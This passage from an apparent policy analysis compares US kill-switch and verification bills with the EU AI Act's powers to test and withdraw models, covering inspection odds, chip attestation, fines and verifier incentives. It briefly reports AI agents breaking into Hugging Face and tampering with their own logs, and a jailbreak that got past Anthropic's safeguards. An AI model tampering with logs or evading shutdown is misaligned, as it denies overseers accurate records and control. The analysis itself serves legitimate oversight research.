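Some invented numbers show what an inspection could achieve. Say that the developer has 500,000 chips, that M normally uses 20,000 of them, and that inspectors can reliably tell what a chip is running. If the company has ignored the order, 4% of the chips are still running M. The chance that *n* random checks all miss it is

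(1 − 0.04)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% after about 75 checks. Now suppose the company has tried to comply but overlooked 200 chips, or 0.04% of the total. With 1,000 random checks, inspectors would still have a 67% chance of finding nothing. They would need about 7,500 checks to bring that below 5%.

So a small team could expose outright defiance in a day, but could easily miss a few hundred chips left running. How much this matters depends on the reason for the order. If the danger was that millions of people could misuse a public chatbot, 200 forgotten chips in a laboratory are a minor problem, but they might be enough for an agent acting on its own to continue.

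### Evidence from chips and data centres

Chips could supply some of the missing evidence through *remote attestation*. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key and returns them. The signature shows that the response came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the chip signed it after the inspector's request.

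Chipmakers already sell attestation to customers who rent servers and want proof that the cloud company has not altered the software handling their data. Checking a shutdown would require more, because ordinary attestation covers the software that a chip starts with but not the model weights, which are data that the software loads afterwards. The software would also have to record a hash of every set of weights it loads, and CISA would have to approve that software before an emergency.

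Even then, a hash identifies only an exact copy. A version of M with slightly different weights would have a different hash, so inspectors would need another way to recognise it. Attestation also covers only the chips inspectors know about. It could show that 20,000 listed chips have stopped running M, but inspectors would have to get the list from the developer, the cloud companies and perhaps the chipmaker's sales records.

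Data-centre records are less precise but much easier to obtain. To bill customers, cloud companies have to record which machines each one used and for how long. Electricity meters show how heavily a data centre is being used. Neither shows which model was running, and when M stops, the developer will probably reassign its chips to another model within minutes, so total use may hardly change. The records are most useful for checking specific claims. If a developer says it has given up 20,000 rented chips but its cloud bill stays the same, inspectors can ask why.

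CISA could use billing and power records as soon as the law took effect. Attestation already works for a narrower purpose, but extending it to every chip that might run a frontier model would be a large engineering project. Companies seem unlikely to finish it within the 90 days the bill gives CISA to write its first rules. In the meantime, CISA could learn a lot by asking each developer to keep a current list of where its weights are and which machines can run them. An inspector who had that list before a shutdown order could start checking it on the first evening.

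### When the fine is smaller than the profit

A company that violated an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The limit for other violations, such as failing to maintain a working switch, would be $2 million a day. Before imposing a fine, CISA would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. It would also consider whether the company had acted in good faith and whether it had reported the violation itself.

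Imagine a developer that earns $50 million a day from a model, after the cost of running it. Let *q* be the chance that CISA detects a violation and imposes the maximum fine. The developer's expected daily gain from ignoring the order, in millions of dollars, is

50 − 20*q*.

Even if detection is certain, the developer keeps $30 million a day after paying the maximum fine. Over 18 days, the length of the June order, it would earn $900 million and pay at most $360 million in fines. For the fine alone to remove the gain, the daily limit would have to be at least $50 million divided by *q*, the chance of detection. That is $50 million if detection is certain and $100 million if the chance is one in two.

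The same maximum fine would be severe for a smaller company. A developer that only just meets the bill's revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A fixed maximum therefore deters the smallest covered companies most, although the largest probably have the most powerful models and the most users. Congress could set the maximum as a multiple of what the model earns, but CISA would then need another figure from the developer's accounts.

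A company that broke an emergency order would face pressures besides fines. CISA could ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who ignored a court's order to stop would risk being held in contempt. The government could stop buying from the company, and it would still have its export-control powers, under which Lutnick threatened criminal penalties in June. Investors might be alarmed, particularly before a stock market listing. Cloud companies might not want to keep serving a customer that was openly breaking the order, and employees might report the violation.

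All this makes open defiance unlikely, so slow compliance is a more realistic worry. In the example, each extra day is worth $50 million to the developer, which could argue that the delay was necessary if its only duty is to act "as soon as practicable". Missing a deadline set in hours would be a clear violation that CISA could punish.

### Objections to the bill

The bill has no rule for ending an order, such as an expiry date or a test that a repaired model must pass, so a developer could do everything the Secretary asked and still not know when it could restart. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill is fairly clear about who would use them. It is no clearer about lifting an order than the letter that Anthropic received,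 although it does offer a route to court.

The bill also doesn't mention training, so officials could stop people from using a finished model but would have no explicit power to halt the development of its successor. It is unclear how far the bill covers internal use. An unreleased model can meet the cost test, and its developer can meet the revenue test through other products, so OpenAI's July prototype might have qualified. A company with nothing on sale would be exempt, however powerful its model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which shows that internal use can harm outsiders, though the sponsors could reply that a deployed model affects far more people.

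CISA may not have enough qualified people to carry out the checks. The bill gives it new duties but no money. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that in November Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress to consider whether the agency had enough staff and investment, and Senate appropriators sought more funding and protection for its workforce. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a separate Republican bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would start a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies. The government's most experienced model testers work at CAISI, in another department. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consult the head of that department, but it gives CAISI no role. CISA could borrow CAISI's staff, though the two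 agencies would need to arrange this before an emergency.

No switch can recall weights that a developer has already released. Maldonado argues that the government should evaluate such models before publication, since nothing can be done about the copies afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that American law does not govern Chinese systems and that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage. Lieu's answer is that closed models are already causing trouble. In *['AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year]*, 

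a post from August by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he says that advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies without authorisation. A switch for those models would be worth having even if it did nothing about the rest. It would be worth less if attackers could do the same thing with a model they had downloaded, so officials would still need to compare models before using it.

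A shutdown can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Maldonado expects careful customers to split their work between suppliers and hesitate to use the best American models in critical operations, which she calls a tax on productivity. The bill partly addresses this concern. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could require companies to prepare a backup or an earlier version. But the developer would notify customers only after receiving the order. It may know that a hospital has an account but not whether the hospital uses the model to draft letters or to check prescriptions. CISA could ask important customers in advance how they use the model.

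Thierer worries more broadly about abuse. He calls a government-mandated switch over a communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if misused, and he expects companies to meet the official safety standard and then stop trying to do better. The bill's proportionality requirement, report to Congress and right to go to court offer some protection against misuse. But the government showed in June that it could already force a model offline with a letter and no hearing, and the bill would not take that power away. An official who found the bill's procedures inconvenient could still ask the Commerce Department to use export controls.

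The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require developers to build a kill switch but let them, rather than the government, decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on September 16, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Developers have the most information about the model, but they also have the most to lose from switching it off. In July, OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and let the test continue.

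### Where the bill stands as the 119th Congress ends

In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors as of October 19, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If it doesn't, he or another member will have to reintroduce it.

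The AI Kill Switch Act's prospects may improve in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. But according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry, and lawmakers have not agreed on which proposals belong in a final law.

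## The FRONTIER Act, with licensed outside verifiers and time-limited emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) addresses two gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no rule for ending a shutdown and gives the developer no right to see the evidence behind it. Both bills reached the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 5 would give licensed outside experts access to the largest AI companies, so that somebody besides the developer knows the facts before an emergency. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for a limited time.

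### What the verifiers would see

The bill calls the outside experts *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). They would be private bodies licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date.

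Only a "very large" developer would need a verifier, meaning one that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Somewhat smaller companies would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own published safety plan. A verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how to calculate that, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

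A developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only in-house. Refusing could cost up to $1 million a day. When METR and Redwood studied the July intrusion, OpenAI decided how long they could look and which dates they could examine. A licensed verifier could demand more than that, and would have to report any important limit on its access. But it would still have to ask, because the bill does not make developers forward their internal alarms. A verifier at OpenAI on June 27 might not have known there was anything to request.

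| What the verifier sends | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | Under Secretary and developer, at the same time | At least every 6 months |
| Ad hoc assessment | Under Secretary and developer | Whenever the Under Secretary requires one |
| Notice that an earlier finding no longer holds | Under Secretary and developer, at the same time | 7 days after the verifier reaches that view |
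| Referral of an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after the verifier reaches that view |

Sending a report to both sides at once gives the company no chance to soften it first. However, the last two deadlines start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, not when it receives the evidence. If a verifier had heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak on June 11 and spent three days testing it, it would have had until June 17 to refer the matter to the Secretary, who in fact acted on June 12. In a fast emergency, officials would gain more from what the verifier already knew about the model than from its referral.

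After a regular report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Section 5 sets no fine for a developer that responds but changes nothing, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The lack of such tools seems to me the bill's most important gap.

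 Without milder powers, an official who receives a bad report has to choose between waiting and issuing an emergency order.

### Provisional and final orders

The Secretary could issue an order only against an *imminent catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

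- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, not the harm, so any foreseeable risk that exists today would qualify. A Secretary could use that reading against almost any dangerous model. A developer would reply that "imminent" must add some limit, and the bill does not settle the question. Under either reading, the Secretary could act before any incident, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not allow.

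The process has two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with its factual basis and main reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Technical assessment | Optional | Required if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
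| Court review | Constitutional claims only | Federal district court in Washington, D.C., then appeal |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too close to wait, but must send a written explanation of why with the order.

Every order must identify the models, describe "with reasonable particularity" where the risk comes from, and list the restrictions and a timeline for complying. It must also state the criteria for formally lifting the order (*rescission*) and any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary can limit an order to certain users or uses, or make it apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. He need not choose the narrowest order that would work, but he must lift any part that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic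 risk.

Under the bill, a Secretary who publishes no methods never has to prepare a technical assessment, which rewards secrecy about testing. Officials have already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and the government's cyber benchmarks are classified. Congress could instead require a short assessment before every final order.

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the developer is entitled to "all information on which the Secretary relied", and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define adequate evidence, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order at any time, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days.

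### The June 2026 order under section 8

The table applies these rules to the order against Anthropic, assuming that Commerce issued a provisional order on June 12 and that Anthropic asked the next day for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

| What section 8 requires | Latest date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a chance to fix the problem, or written reasons for skipping them | June 12 | A phone call with a 90-minute deadline |
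| An order with its preliminary basis and rescission criteria | June 12 | A letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specifics |
| A copy of the order and its basis to Congress | June 15 | House members had to ask for the technical evaluations |
| An answer to the request to lift the order | June 27 | Mythos 5 returned for listed organisations on June 26 |
| A decision after the hearing | July 13 | Commerce had withdrawn the controls on June 30 |
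| The provisional order lapses, seven days after that decision | July 20 | |

If Anthropic had not asked for a hearing, the provisional order could have lasted until July 27.

The FRONTIER Act would have helped most on the first evening. Commerce would have had to write down what it thought the jailbreak did, so Anthropic would not have had to guess which report had alarmed officials. Commerce would also have had to state in the order what would end it. White House officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could ever get past the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. The bill does not require the criteria to be achievable, but officials might have hesitated to put that demand in a document going to Congress. Even if they had included it, Anthropic could still have asked for rescission on the ground that the danger had passed.

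The bill gives the developer the Secretary's information "in a hearing" and sets no earlier deadline, so Anthropic might not have seen the Amazon report until July. It also sets no minimum notice period, so Commerce could have argued that 90 minutes on the phone was enough. A requirement to hand over the evidence within a day of the order would help the developer more than the hearing would.

The developer's right to see everything the Secretary relies on could also cause trouble for the government. According to Semafor, officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. If the Secretary had relied on that intelligence, Anthropic would have been entitled to see it, because the hearing rule has no exception for classified material. Officials might then have left their real reason out of the order. Congress could avoid this by letting a few of the developer's staff with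 security clearances read such evidence.

The June order lasted 18 days, so under the bill it would have remained a provisional order throughout. Commerce would not have had to make a full finding, courts could have reviewed the order only on constitutional grounds, and customers would have had no hearing. A Secretary could in principle keep a model offline for 45 days on a preliminary view and then let the order lapse. A developer that earns $50 million a day from the model would lose $2.25 billion. The bill does bar a second provisional order on the same facts, and it requires the Secretary to publish his reasons if he lifts an order early.

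Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge an order issued any other way directly in court. The clause is meant to prevent a repeat of June, but Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that diversion is a different reason from catastrophic risk. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the decision. If Congress passed both bills, the clause would also undercut Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, unless that act expressly referred to section 8.

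### Whether the jailbreak met the threshold

For Fable 5, the question is whether the jailbreak gave attackers help with a cyber weapon that was "not publicly available". Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not, because several other models found the same flaws and every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit. According to the officials, however, the jailbreak gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described as better at this work than any other model. An attacker with that help could foreseeably cause $1 billion in damage. Even then, much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost business, and the bill does not specify whether lost business counts as damage to property.

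The threshold for a provisional order was plausibly met on June 12. A preliminary determination requires little more than a credible report, and Amazon raised the alarm even though it had reason to protect its investment in Anthropic. A final order would have been hard to justify on the public evidence, because Commerce would have had to state what Fable 5 gave an attacker that a rival model did not. It has never published an answer.

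The case for including Mythos 5 was weaker from the start. Amazon had not reported a way past its safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. The suspected foreign access might have justified restricting it, but Commerce would have had to give that as its reason.

### Checking that the model has stopped

Section 8 does not require anyone to check that a developer has obeyed an order. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the government verify every shutdown that a company confirms, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on punishment. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, so a company earning $50 million a day from the model would still keep at least $40 million. But anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to 10 years, which revenue can't offset. These penalties deter violations only if someone is likely to notice them.

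The ad hoc assessments in section 5(h) could fill part of this gap. The Under Secretary may demand one to validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer has made the corrections its verifier recommended, or to monitor significant changes in risk. The bill does not mention compliance with an emergency order, but the power to monitor changes in risk explicitly covers major changes to a company's operations, and switching off its best model is surely one. The verifier would already have the right to see the company's records and systems, so it could start sooner than an inspector new to the company.

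This would still be weaker than a duty to verify. The Under Secretary could decide not to ask, and the bill sets no deadline for the answer. Section 8 applies to every developer of a frontier model, but only the very large ones would have a verifier. Finding out which chips are running a model is also different work from judging a safety plan, so the verifier might need to hire a subcontractor, which the bill allows.

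The records might also be missing. The bill makes developers and verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but an emergency order would not automatically require a company to preserve its logs. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. OpenAI's agents tampered with their own logs in July, so an investigator arriving a month later would have good reason to want copies stored elsewhere.

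Congress could add a sentence requiring a verifier to check compliance within 48 hours of any order. Even under the current text, the Secretary could make a verifier's test one of the criteria for rescinding an order. The June order could have provided for Fable 5's return once an outside team had confirmed that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique.

### Verifiers with very few customers

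The bill requires a developer to "retain" a verifier but doesn't specify who pays. Developers would presumably choose and pay their verifiers. For the yearly audits, section 4 bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the result. Section 5 has no such clause and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations the Under Secretary would write. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier it finds too strict.

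The small number of customers makes this worse. Suppose that a harsh report makes a client leave with probability *a*, while a soft report adds a probability *b* that the verifier loses its licence. If the verifier has *n* equally valuable clients, a soft report is better for business when

a > n × b.

With invented values of 20% for *a* and 5% for *b*, a verifier with fewer than four clients gains by being lenient with them. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm. But Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If there were five such developers and each of three verifiers had at least one as a client, no verifier could have more than three.

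On paper, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to control catastrophic risk adequately. The verifier can keep its licence by showing that it found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This encourages verifiers to report weaknesses, but also to list every conceivable one. An official with a few hours to decide would then have to work out which of, say, 200 warnings mattered.

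Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except when its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and people who had lost only property could not sue. Some protection is defensible, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any firm that had assessed the model, and few firms might then take the job. But the bill would protect a careless verifier almost as well as a careful one. Limiting immunity to verifiers who had taken reasonable care would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

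There may also be too few qualified assessors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage could keep new companies out. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on the verifiers' capacity and independence. A developer's duty to hire a verifier also begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for a client, so if nobody qualifies, the largest companies continue without verifiers.

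### The case for a market of verifiers

Fathom responds to these doubts by arguing that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so Congress should set one public standard and let licensed organisations compete to find better ways of testing AI. Government could then remove those whose work "does not hold up in the field". This is a good argument against writing one test into law, but it is less convincing about the verifiers' independence, because developers choose their verifiers and may prefer those that cause them the least trouble.

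Obernolte presents the bill as a way to focus oversight on the largest developers while giving them clear rules. Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". Capitol Releases also reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked for clearer auditing provisions.

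The realistic alternative may be weaker. AP reports that in September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A verifier with a legal right to the records and a duty to send its findings to government would be a clear improvement on an auditor the company can dismiss.

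Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have the NSA review models, but Amuse on X cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act. A company might prefer private verifiers because they would be easier to influence, or because it wants one national rule in place of several state laws, and OpenAI's reported support doesn't show which reason applies.

### An office created in one line

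Much of this depends on the Under Secretary, whose office the bill creates in its list of definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the new office would have to write rules for safety plans, for verifiers, and for deciding when a change to a model or plan is significant. It would then license the verifiers and read incident reports. The bill authorises no money for this, apart from fees that cover the cost of a company register.

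The June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had a subtitle on CAISI, according to the earlier *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The Under Secretary could presumably borrow CAISI's testers, but CAISI has been short of money and has lost several directors. The new office would start without staff of its own, which seems a strange way to gather scarce expertise.

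The arrangement also gives one person a lot of influence. The Secretary would issue emergency orders and appoint the official who licenses the verifiers, whose findings might support or contradict those orders. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Senate confirmation and a fixed term would make it easier for the Under Secretary to tell the Secretary that he was wrong.

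### Illinois's audits and a body like FINRA

An Illinois law, SB 315, provides for outside audits of frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among the laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to displace. Section 9 of the July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

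Section 9 has no delayed start, so Illinois could lose the power to enforce its audits as soon as the bill became law, while the first federal audits might come a year later. Verifiers would take longer, since the Under Secretary could take 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one. AVERI asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready. In an emergency, an audit is less useful than a verifier, because a report on whether a company followed its plan last year may reveal little about a jailbreak found this morning, but it is better than having no record at all.

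A reported plan would instead create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA examines and disciplines brokerage firms, which fund it through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker cannot switch to a more lenient examiner, so copying this arrangement would remove the main weakness of section 5. It could also pool scarce experts.

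The drawback is that the whole body would depend on the industry, and a mistake in its methods would affect every company. Because there are only a handful of very large AI developers, each would also have far more influence than one brokerage firm among thousands. Congress could combine the two ideas by collecting fees from all the developers and letting the Under Secretary assign a verifier to each. The verifiers would still compete on their methods but would no longer have to please the companies they assess.

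### Trahan's revision in November

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under this version, Illinois could keep its audits if they protected the public better than the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide that. The comparison would be difficult for a state that audits more companies but examines each less deeply.

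Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also widen the duty to report incidents. Companies would face new audits and disclosures on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build their successors largely without people. This could give verifiers more to examine under section 5, but the published accounts do not specify whether licensed verifiers or ordinary auditors would do the work. They also mention no changes to how verifiers are chosen or paid, or to the emergency orders in section 8. Until the revised text appears, the July version is the best guide to these provisions.

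The bill may lose its Republican support because of the revision. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Ted Lieu, who will help set the Democrats' agenda in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. Broadband Breakfast reports that his own bill on testing and audits would also leave room for stronger state laws.

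## The EU AI Act's powers to demand information, test models and order withdrawal

While Congress debates its bills, the European Union has a law that lets officials demand a developer's documents, test its model and restrict its sale. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land. That delay doesn't apply to Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, which are all newer.

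The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments, seems to have left these powers unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows no amendments to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on August 10.

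### What Articles 90 to 93 allow

The Act is strictest about the most advanced models, which it describes as having *systemic risk*. Their developers must deal with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of outside experts warn the AI Office about these models, and Articles 91 to 93 set out what officials can do.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
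|---|---|---|
| 90 | The panel sends the AI Office a *qualified alert* | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the strictest category |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and other information | The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | The AI Office tests the model, or the Commission appoints outside experts to do so | The documents were not enough to check compliance, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
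| 93 | The Commission requests that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be "necessary and appropriate" |

The Commission's power to test models goes well beyond that of the American and British testing bodies, which depend on developers' agreement. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, so that the company can't learn the test questions.

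A developer that ignores a Commission request under Article 93 risks a fine. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition, so the Commission could apparently use it without testing the model first, although a court would want some evidence that the step was necessary. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for the models inside them. By analogy, withdrawal would stop further supply, and recall would also reach customers who already have the model.

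### Fines for wrong answers

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the Act's rules, refusing documents or access, ignoring a request under Article 93, or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Even €15 million is several times what Cruise paid in penalties for leaving the dragging out of its reports.

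The Commission must show intent or negligence to fine a company, so a company that took reasonable care cannot be fined for an honest mistake. If officials had held these powers in mid-July 2026 and asked OpenAI whether its agents had attacked anyone, OpenAI could have said no and believed it. To fine the company, the Commission would have had to argue that staff were negligent in not following up the June 27 alarm.

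The maximum fine is also less frightening when a developer weighs it against a long withdrawal. Three percent of a year's turnover is what a company takes in over about 11 days. If the model's EU customers bring in a fifth of that turnover, the fine equals

(0.03 × 365) / 0.20 ≈ 55 days

of sales to those customers. A developer that ignored the request for longer than that could come out ahead, unless the Commission fined it again.

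### One alert, from warning to withdrawal

Suppose researchers tell members of the scientific panel that a jailbreak makes a model on sale in the EU help with attacks on hospital networks. The panel's rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), cover the first two steps in the table. The third step uses the time OpenAI and Anthropic took to answer the Commission's questions in November 2026. The days for the other steps are invented.

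| Step | What the rules say about time | Days in the example | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel writes an alert, and at least 31 of its 60 members vote for it | No deadline | 3 | 3 |
| The AI Office decides whether to act and informs the AI Board, which represents the member states | Two weeks from a complete alert | 14 | 17 |
| The Commission requests documents and waits for the reply | The Commission sets the deadline | 18 | 35 |
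| The AI Office consults the Board, gets access and tests the model | The Commission sets the deadline for access; testing has no limit | 28 | 63 |
| The developer responds to the proposed withdrawal | Normally at least 10 working days | 14 | 77 |
| The Commission requests withdrawal | No fixed period | | 77 or more |

That is 11 weeks, more than four times as long as the June order against Anthropic lasted, and it could easily take longer. If the AI Office asks the panel for more detail, the two weeks don't start until the panel has supplied it. Panel members who want to see the developer's documents before they vote need the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office then has two weeks to consider their request. If the developer refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply before imposing a fine.

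Most of this time is optional, though. The AI Office could deal with an alert in an afternoon, and the Commission can use its powers without an alert. The main fixed delay is the 10 working days the developer has to respond. This period comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on product checks that Article 94 applies to AI models. In urgent cases officials can act first, but they must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

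### Whether the Commission can act within days

The procedural rules also let the Commission order *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. On paper, the Commission could therefore act within days, perhaps within one day.

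The infringement test would have been hard to apply in a case like Fable 5. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a developer can do that carefully and still miss a jailbreak, so the Commission would have had to argue that Anthropic's precautions were inadequate. It could instead have tried Article 93, which doesn't require an infringement for a withdrawal, and relied on the exception for urgent cases.

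A developer might also challenge the interim power because the AI Act's articles on these models don't mention interim measures. The power appears only in rules the Commission wrote under clauses letting it set out how it runs evaluations and imposes fines. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it order withdrawal and lets it act urgently before a hearing, so the rules merely combine the two. It is unclear whether disobeying an interim order would itself bring a fine, because Article 101 mentions measures under Article 93 but not interim ones.

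The rules set no expiry date for an interim order, no criteria for lifting it and no duty to check that the developer has obeyed. The AI Office could choose to check by demanding records or access to the model.

### Information requests since August 2026

As far as the public record shows, the Commission has so far used only its power to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date seems more likely, because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of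 their training data.

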